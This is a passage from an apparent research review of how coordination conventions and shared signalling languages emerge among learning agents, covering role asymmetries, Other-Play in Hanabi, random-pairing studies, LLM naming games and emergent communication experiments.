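If x and y start exactly equal, both move to 2/3 and stay there, but any difference between them grows. If x is slightly above 2/3 and y slightly below, going gives the higher reward at the east end and yielding gives the higher reward at the west end, so x rises towards 1 and y falls towards 0. The symmetric equilibrium is therefore stable for a single population without visible roles but unstable once the two roles can evolve separately.

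These equations describe two separate populations, one for each end. Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, study one population whose members are sometimes in one role and sometimes in the other. They track four types, which in the passage would be agents that always go, always yield, go only when East, or go only when West. In games like the passage, nearly every initial mix of types leads to one of the two role conventions, and the mix determines which. In their biological example, the two conventions are that owners fight and intruders flee, or the reverse.

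A single population with randomly assigned roles is equivalent to separate populations when an agent's behaviour in one role is statistically independent of its behaviour in the other. In some games, a link between the two changes how behaviour evolves. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues describe hypothetical birds whose females can insist on a long courtship or not, and whose males can be faithful or not. The best choice for each sex keeps changing as the other adapts. Separate populations cycle forever, while a single population may spiral towards a mixture of behaviours or away from it, depending on how its members' behaviour in the two roles is linked.

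Using one neural network for both ends also links their policies, because they share weights. Until the network learns to condition its actions on its role, it will go about equally often at each end, so x and y start out close together. Training might therefore spend some time near the symmetric equilibrium before a role convention emerges.

*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) used human players to test the difference between one and two populations. The experiment had eight sessions, mostly with 12 players each. Players could switch between an aggressive and a timid action at any time during two-minute periods. An aggressive player earned points at a rate of 15 against a timid one, who earned 3. Two timid players earned 9 each, and two aggressive players earned nothing. The symmetric equilibrium is again to be aggressive with probability 2/3.

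In half of the periods, everyone played against everyone else, and behaviour settled close to this equilibrium. In the other half, the researchers split the players into two groups that played only against each other. The groups moved clearly towards an outcome in which one was aggressive and the other timid, even though the payoffs were then 15 for one side and 3 for the other. Nobody told the players which arrangement they were in, so people can develop a role convention without knowing that they have roles. But group membership was permanent, so the experiment does not show what people do when roles rotate.

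Random roles that everyone can see work much like a traffic light, which shows one driver green and the other red. Game theorists call an outcome based on such a signal a correlated equilibrium. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that when roles don't affect payoffs, the stable outcomes in Selten's model are exactly the correlated equilibria that treat both players alike and leave either player worse off for ignoring the signal.

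### Shuffling labels instead of roles

Even with random roles, separately trained groups can learn different conventions. If half of all training runs settle on "East goes" and the other half on "West goes", two agents from different runs average 0.75 in the passage, compared with 1.5 for agents from the same run.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by shuffling labels. In its simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. If they choose different levers, they score nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine 1-point levers, so two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both chose the 0.9-point lever.

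Other-Play trains a pair of policies to raise

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling of what it sees and does in each episode. One agent's third lever may be the other's seventh, so agreeing on "the third lever" no longer works. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so both agents can always find it.

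Random role assignment changes which agent stands at the east end, but both agents still share the same label for each end. Other-Play removes such shared labels. This helps only if the game has an option that stands out without them. In the passing game, where left and right are interchangeable, every policy scores 0.5 under Other-Play.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colour or rank, and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. The colours can be relabelled in 120 ways without changing the game. Starting from SAD, a strong self-play method, the researchers trained 12 agents of each kind with different seeds and network designs. Some agents also had an auxiliary task of predicting which of their cards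 were playable.

| Training method | With own partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play, although the prediction task alone improved it slightly more. Agents could still develop private codes that treated all colours alike. For example, one agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

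Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On matched decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 cases, tied in two and scored lower in three (p = 0.004).

Hu and colleagues also trained two co-learning populations of four agents each. Agents scored about 23.5 with partners from their own population and 20 with partners from the other. The researchers list this among the approaches that didn't work, because the two populations used colour hints in incompatible ways and avoided a low score only by rarely giving them. The scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because these agents were more alike.

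In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in the theory behind Other-Play. Its original proof assumes that only one policy is best under the objective, but several policies can tie for best and not work together. In their example, players choose between two identical levers in each of two rounds, gaining 1 point if their choices match and losing 1 if they don't. They see each other's first choice before the second round.

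With no labels to rely on, both players choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either plan earns 0.5 on average. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, so they average −0.5. In the experiments, Other-Play learned both plans equally often. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same flaw may explain part of the gap between the Hanabi scores of 23.93 and 15.32.

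They fix it by training several policies and choosing among them with a shared scoring rule. They prove that this solves the formal problem but don't consider it satisfactory, because the shared rule can be as arbitrary as a shared label.

In another of their examples, both players first try to match levers, and one of them has an extra task at the end. The best policies under Other-Play use this difference to decide which player should switch after a failed match. Treutlein and colleagues consider the choice arbitrary and would prefer both players to randomise. The same objection applies to "East goes" in the narrow passage. An arbitrary difference between roles helps agents that train together coordinate, but agents that trained separately may use it in opposite ways.

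They propose that designers should be able to agree on the general idea of a learning algorithm without agreeing on its code or settings. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how well Other-Play works despite such differences in Yokai, a newer coordination benchmark. They trained 22 versions with eight seeds each and discarded the 11 versions that played poorly with their own partners. The remaining agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Different code therefore made coordination no measurably harder, at least in this one game and with the variations this team chose.

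Other-Play also needs somebody to supply the symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train agents at a series of levels, each learning to respond to the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this one level at a time with poor results, but training all levels at once gave competitive scores. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps the relabelling but widens the set of transformations to those that preserve the expected return of the best self-play policies. With just 11 of these transformations, the method trained agents that cooperated well with agents from other training runs.

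### What random roles cost

An agent that plays n roles gets 1/n as much practice at each as an agent that plays only one. With two roles, it needs twice as many episodes to get the same practice at each, though it may need less practice if what it learns in one role helps in the other. It also has more to learn, because it needs a good policy for every role.

If agents differ in ability, random assignment sometimes gives them roles they are worse at. Suppose one cook contributes 3 points at the stove and 1 at the counter, and the other contributes 1 at the stove and 3 at the counter. Fixed roles can earn them 6 points per episode, but random roles average 4. The loss may be worth accepting if the agents will later have to take whichever role is free.

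It's hard to predict how much random role assignment will hurt performance, because practice in one role can help in another. The closest evidence here comes from learning several games instead of several roles. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model learned by playing both sides of simple games against itself. *SPIRAL* compared specialists, each trained on one game, with a generalist trained on all three for the same number of steps. Against a fixed opponent, the generalist won slightly less often than the specialist at tic-tac-toe (54.3 versus 56.6 per cent) and clearly less often at a negotiation game (33.2 versus 39.1 per cent), but more often at a simple form of poker (53.9 versus 48.5 per cent).

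Random roles also make the learning signal noisier if the roles pay differently. Policy-gradient methods sample an action, compare the return G with a baseline b, and change the network's weights in proportion to

(G − b) · ∇log π(a | o),

where a is the action and o is what the agent observed. If the return exceeds the baseline, the action becomes more likely, and if it falls short, the action becomes less likely. The variance of the returns has two parts:

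Var(G) = average variance within a role + variance between the role averages.

Under "East goes", an agent gets 2 in half of its episodes and 1 in the other half. The return never varies within a role, so the first part is zero. The role averages lie 0.5 above and below the overall average of 1.5, so the second part is

½ · (0.5)² + ½ · (−0.5)² = 0.25.

With permanent roles, this second part would be zero too. When two equally likely roles are assigned at random and their average returns differ by d, it adds d²/4 to the variance of the returns. Whether that matters depends on how much the returns vary for other reasons.

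The extra noise can push learning in the wrong direction for a while. Suppose every agent goes when East but yields only 90 per cent of the time when West. The average return is 1.8 at the east end and 0.9 at the west end, or 1.35 overall. If both roles share a baseline of 1.35, an agent that yields at the west end gets 1 point and a signal of −0.35, which makes yielding less likely. Going there gives a signal of −1.35, so the updates still favour yielding on average, but a batch in which the agent yielded every time at the west end would make it less likely to yield there.

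A separate baseline for each role fixes this. With a baseline of 0.9 at the west end, yielding gets a signal of +0.1 and going gets −0.9. Once the convention is fully established, the baselines are 2 and 1, every signal is zero, and the extra variance of 0.25 disappears. The average gradient stays the same because a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen action contributes zero on average.

Liu and colleagues use this method in SPIRAL. The model sees in its instructions which player it is, and the learning algorithm keeps a running average of the return for each game and role:

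b ← αb + (1 − α)G,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the baseline changes. The roles can pay differently even though the same model plays both, since moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, for example.

Without the role baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank during training from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent. With them, it kept writing 1,300 to 1,500 characters of reasoning, and its score rose from 40 to 47 per cent. The version without role baselines had no baseline at all, but a single baseline shared by both roles would hardly have helped. In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so the average over both roles is always zero, and subtracting it changes nothing.

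Some methods encourage specialisation instead of preventing it. In *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), roles emerge during training, and agents with similar roles share what they learn and specialise in particular parts of the task. ROMA improved on the best previous results in a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II. A role in ROMA is a learned way of behaving rather than a position in the game. Randomising the weight each agent gives to the others' rewards changes the agent's type, which is different from a role in either sense.

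## Conventions among randomly paired learners

In the passing game, random re-pairing pushes a population towards passing on the same side, because each agent does better by matching the majority. But an agent sees only one partner at a time and can't identify it, so it has to learn what most of the others do from its own meetings.

Many of the papers on this process use the word "norm" for patterns that are conventions in the sense used here, because no agent in their experiments punishes another.

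### The highest-cumulative-reward rule

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, wanted a rule that designers could build into machines before knowing what the machines would have to agree on. They imagine factory robots that must choose between two kinds of attachment, both invented after the robots were built. Either kind works, but if two robots have different kinds, conversion is costly. The rule therefore can't refer to particular actions or agents, and it has to work from each agent's own experience.

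Under their highest-cumulative-reward rule, an agent adds up what each action has earned it within its memory, and switches if the other action has the higher total. In their coordination game, a match pays 1 and a mismatch costs 1. Suppose that an agent in the corridor has met a left-keepers and b right-keepers while keeping left, and c left-keepers and d right-keepers while keeping right. Then

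total for left − total for right = (a − b) − (d − c) = (a + c) − (b + d).

The result is the number of left-keepers the agent has met minus the number of right-keepers. The agent uses only its own rewards, but it ends up keeping to the same side as most of the partners it remembers.

This works only if a mismatch has a negative payoff. If a match paid 1 and a mismatch 0, an agent that started on the left would have a total of at least 0 for left and exactly 0 for right, so it would never switch.

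Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that a population following the rule will almost certainly share a convention if it plays for long enough, and will then never leave it. The proof describes a lucky sequence of meetings:

1. Two agents that already keep to the same side meet each other repeatedly, until everyone else's memories have expired.
2. One of the two meets a third agent. If the third keeps to the other side, it loses a point and switches.
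3. The original two meet again, which restores the first agent's total, and then the first agent meets a fourth.
4. This continues until everyone has been converted.

Such a sequence is extremely unlikely at any given moment, but its probability never falls to zero, so it must happen eventually. The proof therefore gives little indication of how long a population will take.

The theorem also covers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection takes away 2. Agents that keep losing points by defecting switch to cooperation, and the whole population ends up cooperating, even though any one agent would gain by defecting. But in simulations this took so long that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered the rule useless for most practical purposes in this game.

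### How long agreement takes

An agent that hasn't played yet can't have learned anything, and this sets a minimum time for any rule based on personal experience. After T random meetings among n agents, the expected number that have never played is about n · e^(−2T/n). To bring this below one, T has to exceed

(n/2) · ln n.

For 100 agents, that is about 230 meetings, or 4.6 per agent. For 10,000 agents, it is about 46,000 meetings, or 9.2 per agent. By this minimum, a population 100 times larger needs only about twice as many meetings per agent.

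The rule came fairly close to the minimum in the coordination game. When the n agents remembered the last 3n meetings in the population, they all agreed within 3n · ln n meetings, or about 28 meetings per agent for a population of 100.

A longer memory didn't always help. With full memory, more than 85 per cent of the agents agreed after 800 meetings in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. When agents erased their memories each time they switched sides, this happened in 3,298 trials. Old memories date from before the other agents had settled, so they can slow an agent down. Adding options slowed agreement, but the number of successful trials halved only when the number of options more than quadrupled.

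Brooks, Iba and Sen (2011), in *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms*, work out how fast a small majority tends to grow. Suppose that every agent keeps right with probability p. After each meeting, both agents move their own probability a small step x towards the side that their partner took. If both kept right, the population average rises by 2x/n, and if both kept left, it falls by the same amount. If they chose differently, one agent moves up and the other moves down, and the average stays put. The expected change is

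(2x/n) · [p² − (1 − p)²] = (2x/n) · (2p − 1),

which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. At exactly one half there is no drift until chance breaks the tie.

Brooks and colleagues prove that this process can end only with everyone on the left or everyone on the right. In one set of simulations, populations that started with an average between 0.4 and 0.6 sometimes ended on the left and sometimes on the right. Outside that range, the initial majority almost always won.

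### Learning to drive

Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, used learning algorithms in place of a fixed copying rule. They call the set-up "social learning" to distinguish it from learning repeatedly against the same opponent. They studied two driving problems: which side of the road to use, and who yields when two cars reach an intersection at the same time. Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir (2009), in *Topology and memory effect on convention emergence*, describe the intersection payoffs as high if one driver goes and the other yields, and low if both do the same thing.

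Each meeting randomly assigns one agent to be the row player and the other to be the column player. At an intersection, these positions correspond to seeing the other car on one's left or right. Each agent learns one policy for each position. It sees its partner's action, but not the partner's identity or reward. A convention for the intersection therefore has to depend on position, for example "yield to the car on your right", much like "East goes" in the narrow passage.

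Sen and Airiau varied the size of the population, the number of options and the mix of learning algorithms, and added agents that never learned. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau continued this work in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (2008), with 225 agents on a 15 by 15 grid. Two drivers who chose the same side of the road each got 4 points, and two who chose different sides each lost 1, so drivers who chose at random averaged 1.5. The researchers counted a convention as established once the average reached 3.5. This threshold is strict because agents that choose at random in a tenth of their meetings can average at most about 3.53.

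They compared populations in which everyone used the same algorithm:

| Algorithm | How an agent learns | Rounds to a convention |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Estimates the reward for each side, usually takes the better one, and sometimes experiments | About 100 |
| WoLF-PHC | Shifts its probabilities gradually, and faster when it is doing badly | About 1,000 |
| Fictitious play | Tracks how often partners chose each side and plays the best response | About 50,000 |

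All three populations reached a convention, but the fastest algorithm did so several hundred times faster than the slowest. Over many runs, the populations settled on left and right about equally often.

Mixed populations also reached a convention. Those that combined Q-learning with either of the other algorithms took about 500 rounds, and those that combined WoLF-PHC with fictitious play took about 2,000. Fictitious play settled far sooner alongside faster learners than alone, presumably because the faster learners gave it stable behavior to respond to. Populations with three algorithms and those in which a quarter of the agents used the highest-cumulative-reward rule also reached a convention.

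### Neighbours and hubs

One might expect agents that meet only their neighbors to form different conventions in different places. *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, by Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, reports that Sen and Airiau did find that two groups that rarely met could develop different conventions.

On the grid, however, the whole population agreed every time. Agents agreed sooner when they met only their four nearest neighbours than when they met agents from farther away. Mukherjee and colleagues had thought that local conventions might form and delay agreement. They attribute the faster agreement to the fact that an agent with few neighbours meets each of them more often and can coordinate with them sooner. The effect disappeared in populations with three or four learning algorithms.

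Rival conventions could in principle coexist on such a grid. If a straight border separated left-keepers from right-keepers, each agent at the border would have three neighbours on its own side and one across it. It would average 2.75 points by keeping its convention and only 0.25 by switching. No agent would gain by changing alone, so the border could last indefinitely. However, these learners started out undecided and kept experimenting, and no lasting border formed.

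Villatoro and colleagues found rival conventions that did last. In their networks, a few well-connected agents, called hubs, are linked to one another and to many agents with few links. If a hub is linked to one rival hub and to three less-connected agents that share its convention, three quarters of its meetings are with agents that share its convention, so meetings with the rival seldom change it. When both agents learned from every meeting, such populations could remain divided. When only the agent that started the meeting learned, they eventually agreed, though slowly.

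On a ring, where agents meet only those within a certain distance, larger neighbourhoods led to faster agreement, the opposite of the result on the grid. Information spreads slowly around a ring if agents meet only those next to them, and enlarging the neighbourhood helped until it covered about 30 per cent of the population. The shape of the network may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different rewards. In Villatoro and colleagues' experiments, an agent's reward depended on both players' past actions as well as their current ones.

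The level of agreement required to count as a convention also matters. Villatoro and colleagues required all the agents to choose the same action, because they had seen populations reach 90 per cent agreement and then switch to the other convention.

### Which convention wins

In a symmetric game, the convention that wins may depend on a few early meetings, and agents that never learn can influence the outcome. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, up to four agents on the grid always drove on the right. One such agent did not change how quickly a convention formed, two or three sped it up, and four sped it up further. Four agents are less than 2 per cent of 225, but if all the others are undecided, they raise the average probability of driving on the right from 0.5 to about 0.509. The drift that Brooks and colleagues describe then favours driving on the right.

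When one fixed agent always drove on the left and another always drove on the right, the learners still agreed on a single side, choosing each side in about half the runs. In one run, even an immediate neighbour of the left-driving agent learned to drive on the right.

Payoffs can also decide which convention lasts. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studies a coordination game that many different people play over time. Each player knows only some of what others did in the past and chooses the best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable.

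Suppose two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who chooses hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Stag is then worth hunting only if the partner hunts stag too more than two thirds of the time. Suppose also that each player looks at ten past choices.

| Current convention | Mistakes in the sample needed to make a player switch | Probability that this many particular choices are all mistakes, at a 1 per cent error rate |
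|---|---|---|
| Everyone hunts stag | 4 | 1 in 100 million |
| Everyone hunts hare | 7 | 1 in 100 trillion |

The hare convention is much harder to leave, so in the long run the population nearly always hunts hare, although everyone would be better off hunting stag. In two-player games with two actions, stochastic stability favours the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. When the game is symmetric, this is the equilibrium where both players choose the action that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either one. In the passing game, neither left nor right is risk-dominant, so mistakes favour neither.

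Random errors may take an extremely long time to move a population from one convention to another, as the odds in the table suggest. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison for this observation. Training runs too short for such a switch will mostly show whichever convention formed first. The paper also cites a proof by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that, with suitably chosen mistakes, any stable state of the original process can be the one selected. For instance, stag could be selected if stag hunters almost never made mistakes but hare hunters often did. Learning agents make such "mistakes" on purpose when they experiment, so changing how they explore may also change which convention survives.

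### Language models that agree on a name

More recent experiments have replaced the simple learners with large language models. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) paired models at random and asked each model to choose a name from a list. Both models gained points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise. Each model's prompt contained a record of its recent meetings but nothing about the rest of the population. Groups of 24 to 200 models settled on a single name.

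The models' weights stayed fixed during the game. The points were text in the prompt rather than a training signal, and a model changed its choice only because the record in its prompt had changed. The experiments therefore show that random pairing can also produce conventions among agents that learn from context. They did not test how reinforcement learning would change these models, which date from 2023 and 2024.

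Some names became the convention much more often than others, even when individual models had shown no preference between them. A model can be neutral in its first choice but give up one name slightly more readily than another after a mismatch. Over repeated meetings, that small difference can grow into a strong collective bias, which testing models one at a time would not reveal.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name. Once this committed minority was large enough, it overturned the established convention, but the size required varied widely between models.

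A committed minority well under half the population can change a convention if the other agents have short memories. For example, in a large population, each uncommitted agent might use whichever name most of its last five partners used. If a quarter of the population is committed to a new name, about one in ten of the other agents will have met at least three committed partners in that span, even before anyone else has switched. Those agents adopt the new name, which leads more agents to encounter it and switch. By this calculation, the new name takes over once the committed agents make up about 17 per cent of the population. Language models don't follow so simple a rule, so the figure isn't a prediction for them.

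### Who pays for agreement

Random pairing encourages agents to agree on a convention, but not necessarily one that treats everyone equally. In the narrow passage, swapping ends evens out the agents' rewards, but it doesn't help if they have different skills.

Tang, Gelpi and Cunningham (2023), in *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that produce and sell goods. Choppers succeed at cutting wood 95 per cent of the time but at mining stone only 15 per cent, and miners are the reverse. The specialists in the "Wood" group are mostly choppers, with some miners, and the "Stone" group has the opposite mix. Another group is mostly house builders. An agent can sell two units of a good for one coin only if the market correctly guesses whether it is offering wood or stone. The market is also a learning agent, and it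 observes one code for the seller's group and another for the individual seller.

Simulations with populations of 64, 128 and 256 agents compared this market with one that guessed at random. With random guessing, minority specialists nearly always did the work they were good at. With the learning market, they did slightly more of the majority's work than their own on average, although this varied greatly between simulations. The learning market raised average earnings and the majority's earnings, but lowered the minority's.

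Some rough arithmetic shows why a miner in the Wood group might give up mining. Suppose that the market always expects wood from that group:

| Seller | Average turns per coin |
|---|---|
| Any specialist selling its own good to a random market | 4.1 |
| Chopper selling wood to a market that expects wood | 3.1 |
| Miner selling wood to a market that expects wood | 14.3 |
| Miner selling stone to a market that expects wood | Never sells |

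Chopping wood is a bad job for a miner, but it is better than producing stone it can't sell. If every miner conformed, average earnings would be higher than in the random market only when choppers made up more than about 69 per cent of choppers and miners combined. A market that used the individual codes could avoid the loss because it would learn to expect stone from the miners, who would then earn as much as the choppers.

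Minority agents conformed more in larger populations, and the effect was strongest where the minority was smallest. Tang and colleagues attribute this to individuals becoming harder to tell apart as their number grows, which makes the group code more useful. This explanation fits the results, but two features of the design limit what the results show about randomly paired learners. Every agent sold to one central market instead of meeting other agents in pairs. Agents with the same group and specialism also shared a network, so an individual miner couldn't learn to behave differently from the other miners in its group.

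Random pairing can put similar pressure on a minority without a central market. Suppose agents in the corridor get 2 for matching on their favourite side, 1 for matching on the other side, and 0 for a mismatch, and that everyone starts on their favourite side. If 30 per cent prefer the right, each agent in that minority averages 0.6 by staying there and 0.7 by switching, so they switch. Everyone then keeps left, and the majority gets 2 per meeting while the minority gets 1.

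If 40 per cent prefer the right, they average 0.8 by keeping right and would average 0.6 by switching to the left, so they stay. Those who prefer the left average 1.2 and stay too. The population remains divided, even though everyone, including those who prefer the right, would earn more if they all kept left.

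## Shared languages when agents both speak and listen

In the naming games between language models, both players chose a name and scored only if the names matched, so the payoff rewarded using the partner's word. In a signalling game, the speaker sees which of several objects is the target and sends a symbol, and the listener sees the symbol and picks an object. Both score 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise, so the payoff doesn't reward using the partner's symbols.

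The symbols mean nothing at the start. As *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) explains, a pair can communicate perfectly with any code that gives each object its own symbol. With four objects and 100 symbols, there are about 94 million such codes.

David Lewis described the game in 1969, in the work where he defined convention. The game is now the standard test in emergent communication, the study of how agents develop a signalling system through training. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) used a version with images, called a referential game, in which one agent always spoke and the other always listened. The paper mentioned rotating the roles only as a possible extension, and many later experiments also kept them fixed.

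### Why speakers need not agree

Suppose two permanent speakers, Ann and Ben, share a permanent listener who can't tell them apart.

| | Symbol for a circle | Symbol for a square |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 |

The listener can learn that 1 and 3 both mean circle and that 2 and 4 both mean square. Every episode then succeeds, and neither speaker would gain by adopting the other's words. In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) state more generally that speakers can keep different languages as long as no two of them use the same message for different objects with the same listener. Clashes become likely only when symbols are scarce. If there were two symbols and Ann and Ben used them in opposite ways, the listener would be right half the time, and both speakers would have a reason to change.

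Swapping roles can move speakers toward a shared language only if something connects what an agent hears with what it says, such as shared weights or a reward for imitation. If each agent has separate networks for speaking and listening, nothing it hears can change what it says. Ten such agents would learn just as ten permanent speakers and ten permanent listeners would, except that no speaker would be paired with the listener in its own agent.

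Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, show that even agents that both speak and listen can develop private languages. In their game, two agents each see part of an image, exchange 8-bit messages in turns, and choose the correct caption from ten. In a population of two, the agents did well together, but an agent paired with itself scored 10 per cent, the chance level, because it had learned to understand its partner's code without using it.

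In communities of three, four, five, eight and ten agents, an agent did as well when paired with itself as with the others. This is probably because any two speakers share a listener. With only two agents, A's words only have to make sense to B and B's only to A, so the two can use different codes. When there is a third agent, C, it has to understand both A and B, which is easier if they use the same code. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) identifies the same two conditions for shared interpretations: there are at least three agents, and every agent can interact with every other.

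### Two-way agents with one set of weights

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between agents that both speak and listen and agents fixed in one role. It uses a referential game. Each interaction pairs two agents from a population, one as the speaker and the other as the listener. Both see the same scene of two to ten objects, such as photographs of faces. The speaker sends one of 100 symbols, and the listener picks an object. If the listener picks the wrong one, it learns which object was the target.

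Every agent has two small networks, one that turns an object e into a list of 64 numbers, f(e), and one that does the same for a symbol w, g(w). The agent measures how well they fit by

sim(e, w) = f(e) · g(w) / √64.

A listener picks the object that best fits the symbol it received. A speaker also considers the other objects in the scene, and gives each symbol the score

δ(w) = sim(target, w) − log Σ exp(sim(e, w)),

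where the sum runs over the objects that are not the target. A symbol scores highly if it fits the target well and the other objects badly. The speaker then draws a symbol with probability π(w) proportional to exp(δ(w)/0.1).

After each interaction, both agents adjust their weights to lower a loss. The speaker's loss is

−R · log π(w),

where R is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. A success makes the speaker more likely to use the same symbol again, and a failure changes nothing. The listener's loss has two parts:

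−log p(target | w) − 0.2 · log π′(w).

The first part of the loss trains the listener to pick the target when it hears w. The second part, the imitation loss, uses π′(w), the probability that the listener would have said w if it had been speaking. Giving the imitation loss a weight of 0.2 produced the best balance between success and agreement.

Even without imitation, listening changes how an agent speaks, because it uses the same fits between symbols and objects for both. For example, an agent with only two symbols, a and b, and no preference between them hears a in a scene with two objects. Training raises the fit between a and the target by 0.1 and lowers the fit between a and the other object by 0.1, so the score of a rises by 0.2. If the agent later has to name that target in the same scene, it will say a with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88 per cent, instead of 50 per cent.

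To measure conventionality, the researchers show the same scene and target to every agent and compute the probability that two agents drawn at random use the same symbol. If u_w of the N agents use symbol w, this is

Σ u_w(u_w − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where the sum runs over the symbols used. If seven agents out of ten say one symbol and three say another, conventionality is (42 + 6)/90, or 53 per cent. The measure takes no account of whether the symbol is any use. A population that said the same thing about every object would score 100 per cent, so conventionality means little unless the agents also succeed at the game.

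Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of ten agents for two million interactions on four sets of images. Each cell shows conventionality, with the success rate in brackets.

| Images | Two-way, with imitation | Two-way, no imitation | Fixed roles, no imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 93% (99%) | 76% (99.5%) | 6% (97%) |
| Everyday objects | 94% (99.6%) | 54% (99%) | 2% (98%) |
| Celebrity faces | 83% (97%) | 68% (99%) | 14% (89%) |
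| Everyday scenes | 82% (97%) | 67% (98%) | 10% (83%) |

Agents with fixed roles communicated well but hardly ever agreed on a word. With everyday objects, the fixed-role populations used about 20 symbols, while populations with imitation whose agents both spoke and listened used about four. The fixed-role populations had five speakers, so their total is roughly what we would expect if each speaker had four words that no other speaker used.

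The researchers trained both kinds of population on faces until they reached 95 per cent success, which took the two-way agents about 500,000 interactions and the fixed-role agents about 20 million. Conventionality was 74 per cent in the two-way population and 16 per cent in the fixed-role one, so lack of training doesn't explain the difference.

Fixed speakers had to agree when symbols were scarce, as in the example of Ann and Ben. With ten symbols for the faces, conventionality in the fixed-role populations was 81 per cent, although ten symbols were too few to play the game well. Conventionality fell to 18 per cent with 100 symbols and 6 per cent with 500. Two-way agents settled on 31 to 35 symbols whenever at least 35 were available, and their conventionality stayed above 81 per cent.

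### Role swapping, shared weights or imitation?

To build the fixed-role version, Toquebiau and colleagues made half of the agents permanent speakers and the other half permanent listeners. Each agent took part in as many interactions as a two-way agent would, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the default version also left out the imitation loss, on the grounds that it makes no sense to train a listener for a role it will never play. The researchers therefore ran a further comparison on the faces, with three imitation weights for each kind of population:

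| Imitation weight | Two-way agents: conventionality | Success | Fixed roles: conventionality | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 99% | 14% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 97% | 19% | 86% |
| 1 | 87% | 89% | 34% | 77% |

With no imitation on either side, two-way agents are 55 percentage points ahead. This gap reflects both role swapping and shared weights, and the experiment can't separate their effects because it has no two-way agents with separate networks for speaking and listening. In a sense, the effects are inseparable without imitation, since role swapping without shared weights doesn't change how an agent speaks, and a permanent speaker has no listening experience to share. But if agents imitate, one with separate networks could still train its speaking network to copy what it hears, and it might reach a shared language without sharing any weights.

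Imitation at a weight of 0.2 adds 14 points for two-way agents but only 5 for agents with fixed roles. At a weight of 1, it adds about 19 and 20 points respectively, so imitation isn't always weaker when roles are fixed. In a two-way population, the imitation loss directly changes what the listener will say when it later speaks. A permanent listener never speaks, so the loss can only change how it understands symbols, which then affects the speakers through their rewards. Letting the fixed speakers imitate one another would be closer to imitation in a two-way population.

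Two other design features affect how far the result generalises. Speakers don't learn from failure, so listeners do most of the adapting, which probably makes it easier for permanent speakers to keep private words. The speaker's scoring rule also makes a large difference. In one variant, two-way agents without imitation chose symbols only by their fit to the target, ignoring the other objects. On everyday objects they succeeded 82 per cent of the time, but conventionality was 16 per cent. This variant also rewarded speakers for varying their symbols, which works against agreement, but it still shows that swapping roles with shared weights doesn't guarantee a shared language. When the researchers added imitation to this variant, the agents all ended up using a single symbol and communicated nothing.

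### From 10 agents to 1,000

Toquebiau and colleagues also trained two-way populations of different sizes on everyday objects, giving each agent an average of 100,000 interactions.

| Agents | Total interactions | Average meetings per pair | Success | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
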